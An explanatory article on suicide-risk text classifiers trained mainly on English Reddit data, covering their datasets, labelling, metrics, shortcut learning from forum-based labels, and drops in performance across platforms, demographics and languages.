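# Why suicide-risk text classifiers trained on one country's English social media often fail on other demographics and languages

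## How suicide-risk classifiers are built and whose posts they learn from

A suicide-risk text classifier is a program that reads what people write, usually on social media, and gives each post or writer a label or score for suicide risk. Most of these programs look for suicidal ideation, or thoughts of ending one's life, from passing wishes to plans. Ideation is far more common than suicide, and detecting it is not the same as predicting a death, as García-Martínez, López-del Hoyo and colleagues (2026) stress in their systematic review, *Is it possible to detect suicide risk on social media?* Many people in danger never see a clinician, but some of them write online about how they feel, and a program could flag those posts to a moderator or crisis service.

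Researchers have trained most suicide-risk classifiers on English posts from a few platforms, especially Reddit, an American site divided into topic forums called subreddits. The classifiers often do well on other posts from the same forums. Their accuracy often drops on posts from other platforms, countries, racial groups and age groups, and on posts in other languages, partly because of how researchers build them.

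### From a post to a risk score

The first step is to collect posts. Shing, Nair and colleagues (2018), in *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings*, started from a snapshot of public Reddit posts from January 2008 to August 2015. They took posting in r/SuicideWatch as a sign that a user might be at risk. The forum offers peer support to people who are struggling with suicidal thoughts or worried about someone else. This gave them 11,129 users with at least ten posts each. They added an equal number of users for comparison who had never posted there or in a list of other mental health forums.

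Next, people label the posts. Four experts in suicide assessment read the SuicideWatch posts of 245 users and rated each user's risk as none, low, moderate or severe. Paid crowdworkers, following written instructions, rated 865 users, including those 245. The experts agreed well with one another (0.81 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but the crowdworkers agreed much less (0.55). The crowdworkers' errors were mostly overestimates of risk. For example, they rated 51 of the 115 users whom the experts placed at moderate risk as severe.

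Expert labels are scarce because they are expensive. In *How Technology Impacts and Compares to Humans in Socially Consequential Arenas*, Dooley (2022) calculated that a crowd rating in this dataset cost about 9 cents and estimated that an expert rating would cost $5.35. Proxy labels are the cheapest, because they are taken from something easy to collect instead of an assessment of the person. The usual proxy is the forum, so every post in r/SuicideWatch is labeled suicidal, whatever its writer's state.

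A classifier needs text converted into numbers. Older systems do this by counting words and phrases. *Quantifying Mental Health on Social Media* (Garg, 2021) lists the usual choices: single words and short word sequences (n-grams); TF-IDF, a weighting that favours words frequent in one post and rare elsewhere; and LIWC, software that counts words in categories such as sadness or family. Newer systems use embeddings, long lists of numbers that a neural network learns from large amounts of text, so that words used in similar contexts get similar numbers.

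Any single cue tends to be weak. Ji, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Suicidal Ideation and Mental Disorder Detection with Attentive Relation Networks*, ran LIWC on the Maryland data and found that words about death made up 0.36 per cent of the text of users at moderate or severe risk and 0.22 per cent of the text of comparison users. Words about work were less common among the at-risk users, at 1.80 per cent compared with 2.54 per cent. A classifier combines many such small differences, and nothing in the procedure separates those that reflect suicidal thinking from those that reflect who happens to use one forum.

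Training then adjusts the program's internal weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The output is normally a score, and someone must pick the threshold above which the program flags a case. A lower threshold catches more people at risk but also raises more false alarms. One model in *Characterization of time-variant and time-invariant assessment of suicidality on Reddit* (Gaur, Aribandi and colleagues, 2021) could catch 40 per cent of the users whom psychiatrists had labelled as suicide attempters, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the other users.

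The last step is to test the classifier on posts it was not trained on. Most researchers use a held-out portion of their own dataset, which is an in-domain test. An external test uses data from a different source, population or language, and it is the only way to find out whether the classifier works beyond its original dataset.

### Labelling a post and labelling a person

Ji and colleagues distinguish post-level classification, which uses a single post, from user-level classification, which uses everything a person has posted. The two can produce different labels for the same person. Shing and colleagues told their raters never to lower a rating, so someone who announces a plan to die and later writes that they have decided against it is still labeled severe. A user's label in that dataset therefore records the highest level of risk found in what may be years of posts.

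Gaur and colleagues collected labels for both users and their individual posts. Four psychiatrists first rated each user as a whole with a modified version of the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a standard clinical tool, and later rated the posts one at a time. Their agreement was 0.69 for users and 0.76 for posts. Before making this comparison, the researchers dropped 52 of their original 500 users, all in a category called "suicide indication", because the raters disagreed so much about these users' posts.

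They also describe a person who wrote about having cut both arms and planned suicide, and in a later post about looking for therapy. A model that pooled the two posts put this person in the class for suicidal behaviour, while one that processed them in order assigned the same label as the psychiatrists, "supportive", which is for people who share their experience to help others. Post-level labels avoid this difficulty and are easier to collect in bulk, but a worrying post is weaker evidence about a person than an assessment of that person.

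### What the scores measure

Suppose a classifier reads the posts of 1,000 people, of whom 50 are truly at risk. The counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At risk | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Not at risk | 60 | 890 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of people truly at risk whom the classifier flags, which in this example is 40 of 50, or 0.80. Precision is the share of flagged people who are truly at risk, here 40 of 100, or 0.40. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.80 × 0.40 / (0.80 + 0.40) = 0.53, and is low if either is low. Plain accuracy is high, at 0.93, but a program that flagged nobody would reach 0.95.

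Unlike those numbers, AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen at-risk case scores above a randomly chosen other case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. A classifier can rank people well and still be badly calibrated, meaning that its predicted probabilities don't match how often people are actually at risk. If a classifier is well calibrated, about 30 of every 100 people given a probability of 0.3 should be at risk.

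With more than two risk levels, researchers often report macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each level. Shing and colleagues trained a classifier on crowdworkers' labels and tested it on the 245 expert-rated users. It scored 0.46. On the same users, the crowdworkers scored 0.50 and the two experts with detailed instructions scored 0.84, though those experts' ratings had contributed to the consensus used as the answer key. In a separate experiment, a classifier had to distinguish future SuicideWatch posters from comparison users by their posts in unrelated forums during the preceding days. Its F1 was about 0.65, on groups of nearly equal size.

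### The main English datasets

Four datasets recur throughout this literature, and all of them draw on r/SuicideWatch.

| Dataset | Source and period | Size | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMD (University of Maryland Reddit Suicidality Dataset) | Reddit posts of SuicideWatch users, 2008–2015 | 11,129 users and as many comparison users | One per user: experts for 245, crowdworkers for 621 |
| C-SSRS set | SuicideWatch and related subreddits, 2005–2016 | 500 users, 15,755 posts | One per user, by four psychiatrists |
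| SDD (Suicide and Depression Detection) | SuicideWatch posts from December 2008 to January 2021, plus r/teenagers | About 232,000 posts | One per post: the forum |
| SWMH | Five subreddits, no dates given | 54,412 posts, 10,182 of them from SuicideWatch | One per post: the forum |

The UMD counts are for the current release, which the University of Maryland describes on its *UMD Reddit Suicidality Dataset* page. Researchers who want it must show ethics board approval and apply to a committee. SDD is open to anyone. Its maker put it on Kaggle, a data-sharing site, after finding no public dataset for the task. According to Baselight's *Suicide And Depression Detection* entry, SDD's non-suicidal half comes from r/teenagers, a forum aimed at one age group. The easiest sets to get are also the largest, and no clinician reviewed any of their posts.

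Ji and colleagues, who assembled SWMH, had their models identify which of five forums a post came from, a harder task than SDD's. Four of the forums are about depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder or suicide, and the fifth, r/offmychest, is a place to unburden oneself. The best model was right 65 per cent of the time.

These datasets contain almost no information about the people who wrote the posts. A Reddit account requires only a username and a password. Shing and colleagues removed the usernames to protect privacy, and they had no health records or questionnaires to link to the posts. Gaur and colleagues group their users by risk level and by whether the account was a "throwaway", opened to post anonymously, but not by age, sex, race or country. The descriptions of SDD and SWMH don't break users down by these demographics either.

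Even the writers' country has to be inferred. Americans are the largest national group on Reddit, so the datasets probably lean American, but nobody counted. Gaur and colleagues print one sample post, altered for anonymity, by a 27-year-old on 700 euros a month, which hints at a writer in Europe. The American influence on the labels is easier to establish, because the UMD experts who decided what counted as severe were trained in American practice. They were a suicide-prevention coordinator for the Veterans Administration, a committee co-chair at the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, a clinician at Boston Children's Hospital and a doctoral student who studied suicidality among minority youth.

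Newer datasets still draw mostly on this source. *RSD-15K* (2025) provides user-level risk labels for people who posted in r/SuicideWatch. *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection* (2026) includes 37,821 posts from late 2022, taken from r/SuicideWatch and other subreddits. Two coders read every post, which is a real improvement over forum labels, but the posts still come from the same population.

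Mental health research on social media generally has the same gap. In slides on their 2021 review of mental health datasets, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze observe that several teams had matched their cases and comparison users on demographics, but none had sampled people to represent the general population. According to *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media* (2021), most depression datasets took their labels from users' behaviour or self-reported diagnoses, and researchers kept putting off the question of demographic balance. Garg's table of user features for stress, depression and suicide classifiers lists location but cites no study for it.

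### The field in 2026

The most recent overview, which García-Martínez and colleagues updated in September 2026, reviews 18 studies of suicide risk on social media. It covers only part of the field because it includes only English-language articles and models that use some psychological information, such as measures of hopelessness or counts of emotional words. Only 8 of the 18 studies directly reported basic demographics. In those that reported gender, women were usually the majority, at 63 to 100 per cent of the sample, although men die by suicide at considerably higher rates.

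The reviewers rated each study with PROBAST+AI, a checklist for bias in prediction models. They rated thirteen at high risk of bias, five at unclear risk, and none at low risk. Common faults were small or unbalanced samples, no independent validation, information leaking from the training data into the test data, and little attention to calibration.

The highest AUC in the review, 0.995, comes from a model tested on 57,306 short texts compiled from Twitter and collections of suicidal writing, about half of them suicidal. In studies that recruited people or asked users directly, with a questionnaire or a question about suicidal thoughts, the reported AUCs fell between 0.61 and 0.87. Some of those studies used images as well as text, and the tasks differ too much for a strict ranking. Even so, near-perfect scores most likely arise partly because it is easier to tell two collections of text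 apart than to identify which of several hundred ordinary users have had suicidal thoughts.

### Languages other than English

For *A Survey on Multilingual Mental Disorders Detection from Social Media Data* (2025), Bucur, Zampieri and colleagues searched for social media datasets on any mental disorder in languages other than English and found 108, in 25 languages. More than twenty are in Chinese, and Arabic and Spanish have about ten each. French, Polish, Turkish, Greek and Hebrew have one each. Hindi appears once, in a set of code-mixed posts, which combine Hindi and English.

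The total of 108 data sets overstates what is available for building a suicide-risk classifier. Depression is the most common subject, and noticeably fewer sets cover suicide. Only 23 of the 108 are free to download. Researchers can get another 15 by contacting their creators and four by signing an agreement, while four are closed. The published papers do not mention access for the remaining 62.

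Non-English datasets also differ from English ones in their platforms and labels. Twitter is their most common source, Reddit is rare, and many come from national platforms such as Sina Weibo in China, VKontakte in Russia or Pantip in Thailand. Their labels are based on sources ranging from clinical interviews to users' own statements that they have a diagnosis. Bucur and colleagues point out that such statements are less likely where mental illness carries more stigma. A researcher who tests a Reddit-trained English classifier on Thai posts therefore changes the language, the platform and usually the meaning of the label at once. If the score falls, the researcher needs further experiments to find out which change was responsible.

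### Three kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data people use it on. To separate its forms, let x be a text, and let y be 1 if its writer is at risk and 0 otherwise. Then p(x) is how often each text appears, p(y) is the share of people at risk, and p(y|x) is the share at risk among people who write a particular text x. A classifier's score is an estimate of p(y|x) learned from the training data.

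**Covariate shift** is a change in the kinds of text a classifier encounters, p(x), while the risk that any given text indicates stays the same. For example, suicidal posts in the 2026 benchmark suite averaged 851 characters, while Twitter long capped its posts at 280. A classifier trained on the longer posts has few short examples to learn from. Adding short posts to the training data can fix this, and if the data already contain a few, giving them more weight in training can also help.

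**The share at risk, p(y), changes.** Half the posts in SDD are labelled "suicide", but the share among ordinary users is far smaller. This lowers a classifier's precision even if suicidal people and everyone else write just as they did in the training data. The invented classifier in the table above had a precision of 0.40 when 5 per cent of people were at risk. With the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be 0.93 on a dataset where half were at risk.

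The probabilities go wrong as well, but by a factor that anyone who knows the two shares can calculate:

new odds = old odds × (odds of being at risk in the new population ÷ odds of being at risk in the training data)

A score of 0.9 from a classifier trained on a balanced set means odds of 9 to 1. Where 5 per cent of people are at risk, the odds before reading the text are 1 to 19, so the corrected odds are 9 to 19, a probability of about 0.32. In this case p(y|x), the probability of risk given the text, also changes, but multiplying the odds by the same known ratio, 1/19, corrects it for every text.

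When the same words indicate different levels of risk in different populations, p(y|x), the probability of a label given the text, changes. This is usually called concept shift. In Britain, "I might top myself" commonly means "I might kill myself", while in the United States it means "I might outdo my last performance". If, to use invented figures, 2 in 100 Americans and 60 in 100 Britons who write the sentence are at risk, a classifier trained on one country's posts will misjudge the sentence in the other's. Adjusting for the overall share of people at risk will not correct this, because the adjustment would also change the scores of sentences that mean the same in both countries.

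More data of the old kind cannot help here. A classifier's error on a given text has two parts. One comes from having seen too few examples, and it shrinks as the number of training examples, n, grows. The other is the gap between the two populations, and n does not enter into it. For an ideal learner with unlimited American posts,

error on x → | p_American(y=1|x) − p_British(y=1|x) | = | 0.02 − 0.60 | = 0.58

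Adding a thousand more American posts that contain the phrase would reinforce the classifier's estimate of 0.02, which is correct for Americans but may be wrong for other groups.

Whether a difference between populations counts as a change in texts or a change in meaning depends partly on how much x contains. If the post also mentions the NHS or a town in Yorkshire, those words indicate the country, and a classifier trained on enough British posts could learn to interpret the phrase accordingly. In either case, the classifier lacks labelled writing from the new population. An in-domain test won't reveal the problem because the held-out posts are also American, and 0.02 is correct for them.

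## Labels that record the forum and not the risk

The largest public datasets, SDD and SWMH, label each post by the forum where it appeared. A model trained on these labels estimates the probability that a text came from r/SuicideWatch, but its users read the output as the probability that the writer is at risk. These probabilities would match only if everyone who posted there were at risk and nobody who posted elsewhere was.

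Many people who post in r/SuicideWatch are not suicidal themselves. The C-SSRS set contains 500 users, all of whom had posted there. In *Rethinking Suicidal Ideation Detection*, Dzafic, Kavut and Bayram (2025) count 207 of them in the two categories that psychiatrists used for people who were not suicidal, while figures that Gaur and colleagues published in 2021 give 174. Some of these users were offering support, and others mentioned a divorce or a bereavement in sympathy with someone else. Even the post that opens a thread may be about another person. One such post in the *Detection for Suicide* dataset on Hugging Face is labeled "suicide", but its writer is worried because a former wife is threatening to kill herself.

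### How a classifier learns the forum

SDD makes a model's task easy because the model never has to tell suicidal posts from other writing about misery. According to Baselight, an earlier version had separate classes for r/SuicideWatch, r/depression and r/teenagers, but the current one has only suicidal and non-suicidal posts. Dzafic and colleagues confirm that the depression posts are gone. Hugging Face's *suicide prediction dataset phr*, a cleaned collection of such posts, contains long accounts of abuse and failed treatment alongside short posts about birthdays, Lego and the game Fortnite. *Suicidal Ideation Detection Reddit Dataset* (Mafi and Alam, 2023) also takes its suicidal texts from r/SuicideWatch and the rest from other parts of Reddit.

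The suicidal posts in SDD average 202 words and the others 61, a difference large enough to classify many posts by length alone. If the lengths in each half follow a log-normal distribution (many short posts and a long tail) with the averages and spreads that Dzafic and colleagues report, a program that only counted words would reach an AUC of about 0.84.

Training picks up such differences whatever their cause: cues common in r/SuicideWatch come to push the score up, and cues common in r/teenagers push it down. Take a post that is long, mentions depression and doesn't mention school. Suppose, with invented figures, that long posts are 3 times as common in r/SuicideWatch as in r/teenagers, mentions of depression 10 times as common, and posts without school 1.5 times as common. If the cues are independent and the two forums supply equal numbers of posts, then

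odds of r/SuicideWatch = 1 × 3 × 10 × 1.5 = 45, a probability of 0.98

The program can label a post with 98 per cent confidence, and usually identify its forum correctly, without any evidence that the writer is thinking of suicide. Researchers call this shortcut learning. The model relies on a cue that predicts the training label but is not what the label is supposed to measure. An in-domain test can't expose the problem because the cues also predict the labels of the held-out posts.

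A popular classifier, *roberta-base-suicide-prediction-phr*, had an F1 of 96.5 out of 100 on held-out posts, with very little information about whose risk each post described. According to its Hugging Face page, the maker removed stop words, very common words such as "I" and "my", from the posts before training. Without them, a post about the writer's own wish to die can look much like a post about a brother's.

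Dzafic and colleagues also ran two general emotion detectors, neither trained to find suicidal ideation, on SDD. They found mainly sadness, anger and fear in the suicidal half, and mainly neutral emotion and anger in the other half. A classifier can therefore solve much of the task by detecting distress.

### Two public classifiers on three datasets

Dzafic and colleagues then tested two ready-made suicide-risk classifiers. The training data for the first, SENTINET, included the whole C-SSRS set, some Twitter collections and 8,532 posts that also appear in SDD. The second, which they call RoBERTa after the language model it is built on, is the one trained without stop words.

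For C-SSRS, the researchers counted the labels for ideation, behaviour and attempt as suicidal and the other two as non-suicidal. For SWMH, they counted posts from r/SuicideWatch as suicidal and posts from the other four forums as non-suicidal. Scores are out of 100, and an AUC of 50 is no better than random guessing.

| Dataset | SENTINET: F1 | RoBERTa: F1 | SENTINET: AUC | RoBERTa: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
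| SDD | 96.6 | 96.9 | 99.5 | 99.5 |
| SWMH | 45.3 | 59.5 | 82.4 | 81.0 |
| C-SSRS | 54.7 | 16.3 | 57.3 | 55.8 |

Both classifiers were almost perfect on SDD but close to chance on the psychiatrists' labels, even though SENTINET had trained on the C-SSRS posts. Their results on SWMH, which also uses forum labels, were mixed. Dzafic and colleagues conclude that models built on automatically labelled data perform "source attribution", meaning they identify the subreddit a post came from. Dzafic and colleagues argue that researchers who use such data should stop claiming to detect suicidal ideation.

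### Does the experiment support that conclusion?

Part of Dzafic and colleagues' case is that the classifiers did well on SDD despite having seen few of its posts, but RoBERTa had probably seen most of them. They found only 216 posts shared between its training data and SDD. However, the model's page lists about 186,000 training posts, or 80 per cent of the collection. That implies a collection of about 232,000 posts, which is the size of SDD, and Dzafic and colleagues themselves list SDD as the model's training data. A search for exact matches would miss copies that had lost their punctuation and stop words. RoBERTa's held-out score of 96.5 is almost the same as its 96.9 on SDD, so the leak barely inflates the number, but the 96.9 is no longer evidence that the model carried its skill over to new data.

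The C-SSRS scores have a different problem, because the psychiatrists gave each person one label but Dzafic and colleagues scored posts. In their tally, the numbers of authors under the five labels add up to 500, so every post must have inherited its author's label. A post about exams by someone with suicidal thoughts therefore counts as suicidal, and a classifier that reasonably calls it harmless is marked wrong.

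This could lower the AUC a good deal. Let q be the share of posts by at-risk users that contain no sign of suicidal thinking, and s the share of posts by other users that do contain one. A classifier that read every post perfectly and answered yes or no would score

AUC = 1 − (q + s) / 2

With q = 0.5 and s = 0.3, the result is 0.60, hardly better than SENTINET. The value of s may well be high, because supportive users often describe their own past crises, but a q of 0.5 looks too high. When the psychiatrists later labelled individual posts by 448 of the users, Gaur and colleagues counted only 1,170 supportive or uninformative posts out of 7,327.

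Long, Cabral and colleagues (2022), in *A Quantitative and Qualitative Analysis of Suicide Ideation Detection using Deep Learning*, had the same difficulty with the Maryland data. They labelled each of 1,105 posts with its author's risk level and trained models to predict that level from the post alone. Most of their neural networks were right 45 to 60 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "severe" would have done about as well, because 58 per cent of the posts had that label. The researchers attributed the poor results to labels that had nothing to do with the text of the individual post.

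Inherited labels alone can't explain RoBERTa's 16.3, however. Dzafic and colleagues describe their F1 as a macro average, but a classifier that labelled every C-SSRS post non-suicidal would have a macro F1 of about 30. The 16.3 is more likely the F1 for the suicidal class alone. If so, and if its precision was above one half, RoBERTa flagged only 9 or 10 per cent of the posts labelled suicidal. Inherited labels could fully explain this only if about nine in ten posts by at-risk users contained no sign of risk.

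Length may be a better explanation. Posts in C-SSRS average between 66 and 89 words, depending on the label, which is close to the r/teenagers average in SDD and far below the r/SuicideWatch average. A model that had learned to associate suicide with long opening posts would flag few of them. The C-SSRS posts come from r/SuicideWatch and other mental health forums, so a model that recognised the forum should have flagged a large share of them. RoBERTa seems to have learned the contrast between one forum's long posts and another's short ones, which is narrower than "source attribution" suggests. Retraining the model on SDD posts cut to equal length would test this explanation.

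### Why SWMH has a high AUC and a low F1

In SWMH, a classifier has to pick out the 10,182 posts from r/SuicideWatch among 54,412. Another 18,746 are from r/depression, and SENTINET flagged most of those as well. If it caught 95 per cent of the r/SuicideWatch posts, and its F1 of 45.3 is for the suicidal class, its precision was about 30 per cent, with about 9,700 correct flags and 22,900 false ones.

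If a classifier gives a depression post a score of 0.8 and a suicidal post 0.95, it has ranked them correctly, so the pair doesn't lower the AUC. But a threshold of 0.5 flags both as suicidal. That threshold may suit a dataset in which half the posts are suicidal and the other half are teenage chat. It is too low for one in which 19 per cent are suicidal and most of the rest are about mental illness.

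Some of the posts counted as false positives may also express suicidal ideation. People in r/depression write about wanting to die too, but because posts are labeled by forum, flagging one of these counts as an error. The low F1, like the high F1 on SDD, is therefore weak evidence of how well SENTINET detects suicidal ideation.

The AUCs above 80 suggest that the classifiers learned more than length. Posts in r/offmychest average 250 words and those in r/SuicideWatch average 182, so a word counter would rank many of them in the wrong order. The Reddit-trained model in *Online suicide ideation detection (OnSIDe)* also reached 84 per cent accuracy on Twitter posts, down from 93 on Reddit, and it would be hard to do that by recognising a subreddit. The models have probably learned a mixture of suicidal language, general distress and forum habits, but a score on SDD doesn't measure the proportions.

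### Disagreement between human readers

Human annotators can replace forum labels, but they may disagree about the same post. Dzafic and colleagues built a Turkish corpus of 7,874 posts from Ekşi Sözlük, a site where people write under shared headings and don't reply to one another. They collected everything posted between May 1999 and March 2025 under six headings about suicide or not wanting to exist. Two researchers agreed on only 54 per cent of the posts when sorting them into four groups: suicidal ideation, ideation mixed with discouragement of suicide, opposition to suicide, and everything else.

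Most of the disagreement was about the finer categories. For 2,305 posts, the researchers agreed on whether ideation was present but chose different labels. They disagreed about its presence in 1,335, so they agreed on this basic question for 83 per cent of posts. If each researcher found ideation in about 69 per cent of posts, the share in the final labels, they would agree on 57 per cent by chance alone. Corrected for chance, their agreement would be about 0.6.

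Dzafic and colleagues used two large language models, ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5, to settle the finer disagreements. If a model's label matched one of the researchers' labels, that label became final. In the 380 cases where neither model matched, the team picked one of the two human labels at random. An expert labeled all 1,335 posts where the researchers disagreed about whether ideation was present, and in 231 of them chose a label that neither researcher had given.

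They call the result a gold standard, but that overstates it, because the procedure determines only what a post appears to express, and nobody assessed the writers. One of the headings is an invitation for users to write their possible suicide notes, and some people may have answered it as a literary exercise.

Dzafic and colleagues did not run an English suicide-risk classifier on the Turkish corpus, so their study also doesn't show whether one would work in Turkish. They ran two multilingual sentiment models and two Turkish emotion models, none of which reliably separated suicidal from non-suicidal posts. The two sentiment models' scores were also barely correlated (0.098, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is none). Sentiment is the wrong thing to measure here, because someone who pleads with others not to kill themselves may write just as sadly as someone who is planning to. Dzafic and colleagues,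 who trust their labels, instead attribute the poor results to the models.

### Checking labels against clinical assessment

Readers can agree about a writer and still be wrong. The University of Maryland recommends its expert labels for final testing because the experts agreed strongly with one another, but they saw only posts. Two clinicians can give the same rating based on a person's posts when that person would have told them something different in an interview.

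Researchers have known about this gap since at least 2019, when Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues published *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, which covers mental health prediction in general. *Before the Labels* (Garg, Rao and colleagues, 2026) cites it among the works that made researchers uneasy about consent, the reliability of self-reports and generalisation in social media data. Those worries led some teams to take labels from hospital records.

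Garg and colleagues argue that hospital labels need the same scrutiny. They examined ScAN, a dataset of 12,759 clinical notes from 697 stays at a Boston hospital. A single trained annotator marked passages about suicidal ideation and suicide attempts, and a physician independently reviewed 330 of the notes, or 2.6 per cent. Of the passages labelled as showing present ideation, 27.8 per cent contained references to the past, such as a mention of the patient's psychiatric history. A system built on the dataset merged attempts labelled "unsure" with those labelled "negative", so a note that left the patient's intent unclear counted the same as one that ruled out an attempt.

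Garg and colleagues did not train a classifier, so their prediction that models will mistake old ideation for current ideation remains untested. They also studied clinicians' notes, which are very different from Reddit posts. Their study still weakens the assumption that a label has a clear meaning if it comes from a clinical source. ScAN selected patients by billing codes for suicide and overdose, and by one estimate such codes capture about 3 per cent of suicidal ideation. Patients whose ideation nobody coded are missing from the data, much as people who never post in r/SuicideWatch are missing from SDD.

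### Why the shortcut fails first for people outside the forum

A forum's habits can stand in for risk only among people who share them. Suppose a classifier flags 95 per cent of at-risk people who write in the style of r/SuicideWatch and 10 per cent of at-risk people who don't. In group A, 80 per cent of those at risk write in that style, and in group B only 20 per cent do. With these invented figures,

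recall in A = 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.78

recall in B = 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.27

Though the classifier treats any two posts in the same style identically, it misses almost three quarters of the at-risk people in group B. If they make up 2 per cent of all at-risk people in the test data, overall recall falls only from 0.78 to 0.77, so the researcher is unlikely to notice.

Group B could be people who write shorter posts, use another platform or describe different troubles. Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, point out that depression, anxiety, relationship problems and hopelessness are common in the suicidal class of training data, while racism and immigration are rare. A model can learn to treat a common topic as sufficient proof of risk and respond too weakly to a rare one. To look for this, they compared a model's internal activations for posts on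 a given topic with those for unrelated posts. When they trained a model on a mix of Maryland data and synthetic posts about the rare topics, its activations for immigration and financial crisis became more distinct from those for unrelated posts. This is consistent with the original data having too few examples of those topics. It doesn't show how many immigrants a classifier would miss, because they studied topics and didn't know who wrote the posts.

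SDD is particularly risky for teenagers because its non-suicidal examples come from their everyday conversation. A model may learn that talk of school or games signals low suicide risk, and so give a lower score to a suicidal teenager who mentions them. Labeling posts by forum also marks real distress as safe. In the cleaned collection on Hugging Face, one writer who refers to the rules of r/teenagers describes a family conflict and a breakdown, and begs for help.

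Hand labelling posts within a single forum removes part of the problem. *RSD-15K* has manual labels for 14,613 posts by 1,265 users, all from r/SuicideWatch in 2020 and 2021. A model trained on it can't score well by recognising the forum, so it has to rely on differences among the forum's users. But the training data includes no examples of how at-risk people write anywhere else.

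## What happens when the platform changes

A classifier trained on one platform usually does worse on another, even when all the posts are in English. In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (2020), one of the first systematic tests, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze found a substantial loss in performance when they moved depression classifiers between Twitter and Reddit. Their code repository, *emnlp 2020 mental health generalization*, lists five datasets, two from Twitter and three from Reddit.

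They also found confounding factors that can inflate in-domain scores. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) sums these up as temporal and topical artifacts. If most of the depressed users' posts come from 2016 and most of the comparison posts from 2013, a classifier can separate the groups by references to the news. If the depressed users often post in health forums, it can identify them by drug names. Like the forum cues in SDD, these cues fail elsewhere, so some of the accuracy lost on a new platform had nothing to do with depression. In-domain scores are still very high in this field, with F1 between about 93 and 99 per cent on the four Reddit datasets in *A Benchmark Suite of Reddit-Derived Datasets for Mental Health Detection*.

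### What differs between platforms

The most obvious difference between platforms is post length. A Reddit post can run to 40,000 characters and a tweet to 280, according to *Analyzing Suicide Risk From Linguistic Features in Social Media*. A Reddit user can describe a divorce, a relapse and a plan in one post, while a Twitter user may spread the same account across a dozen tweets. *Detecting Suicidal Ideation on Forums* points out that a classifier misses the context if it processes such short posts one at a time, but if it processes everything a person has written, the few suicidal posts are diluted by all the others.

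Anonymity and audience affect what people are willing to write. Reddit users can open a throwaway account for one sensitive post, and in r/SuicideWatch they address strangers who came to talk about suicide. Many people on Twitter write for followers who know them, and may hint or joke where a forum user would state a plan. Moderators also decide what stays up. If one site deletes every post that mentions a method and another leaves them up, a classifier's training data from the first site will lack some of the most explicit cases.

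Some cues exist on only one platform. In *A unified framework for cross-domain and cross-task learning of mental health conditions*, Chua, Caines and Yannakoudakis (2022) note that the best systems in a 2019 competition on the Maryland suicide-risk data often used features such as how frequently someone posted on Reddit. They built a classifier without such features, using words, parts of speech, pronoun counts and emotion scores. On users' SuicideWatch posts alone, its macro F1 was 47.9 out of 100, almost equal to the competition's best score of 48.1. When the task allowed all of a user's posts, it scored 33.4, while the winner, which also used the list of subreddits each person had posted in, scored 47.0. The two systems differed in other ways too, but much of the winner's advantage would probably have been lost on Twitter, which has no subreddits.

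Platforms also differ in who uses them. Chua and colleagues cite estimates that a widely used Twitter dataset on depression and post-traumatic stress is about 80 per cent white and nearly 90 per cent female. In a 2016 survey, Reddit's users were mostly male and under 25. When a classifier is trained on one of these sources and tested on the other, the result partly reflects how well it transfers between genders.

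Even two datasets from the same platform can be very different. In *Cross-evaluation of social mining for classification of depressed online personas* (2021), Trifan and Oliveira used two sets of Reddit users who had reported a depression diagnosis, each with comparison users. In the larger set, the depressed users wrote about 70,000 words each on average and the comparison users about 21,000. In the smaller set, the depressed users wrote less than the comparison users, about 16,000 words compared with 21,000. A support vector machine classifier using weighted word counts had an F1 of 0.68 on held-out users from the larger set and 0.42 on the smaller set.

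The loss looks large partly because the smaller set is a harder test. The same type of classifier scored only 0.33 on it after training on that set's own 486 training users. Another type scored 0.49 after transfer and 0.50 when trained on the smaller set. These comparisons are rough because the transfer scores cover the whole set and the others only its test portion. A drop in score between datasets reflects both how poorly the classifier transfers and how hard the new test is. To separate the two, a researcher also needs the score of a model trained on the new data.

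### The five-axis audit

Pall and Yadav (2026), in *Cross-Platform Generalisation Failure in Mental Health Natural Language Processing*, measured how well models rank posts, how well calibrated they are, whether the differences are statistically significant, whether prediction rates hold steady across platforms, and whether the same words drive the predictions. They trained four models based on BERT and RoBERTa, two widely used language models, on 35,556 posts from a Kaggle collection labelled normal, depression, anxiety or stress. They then tested the models on 7,620 held-out posts, 6,257 Reddit comments and 2,883 tweets.

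One of the four models was trained on the corpus the Reddit comments came from, so the table gives the range for only the other three.

| Test data | AUC | Macro F1 | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle (in-domain) | 0.983–0.987 | 0.862–0.883 | 0.928–0.936 | 0.056–0.060 |
| Reddit | 0.637–0.685 | 0.303–0.332 | 0.754–0.768 | 0.208–0.229 |
| Twitter | 0.596–0.611 | 0.284–0.317 | 0.409–0.460 | 0.506–0.542 |

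Pall and Yadav report that the models' AUC fell by 30 to 35 per cent on Reddit and 38 to 40 per cent on Twitter. These percentages understate the loss because guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not zero. The models lost 62 to 72 per cent of their advantage over guessing on Reddit and 77 to 80 per cent on Twitter. On Reddit they were right less often than a program that always answered "normal", which by the audit's figures would have been right about 81 per cent of the time. BERT's recall for depression was 83 percentage points lower on Reddit than on the Kaggle posts, so it found at most 17 per cent of the Reddit comments labelled as depression.

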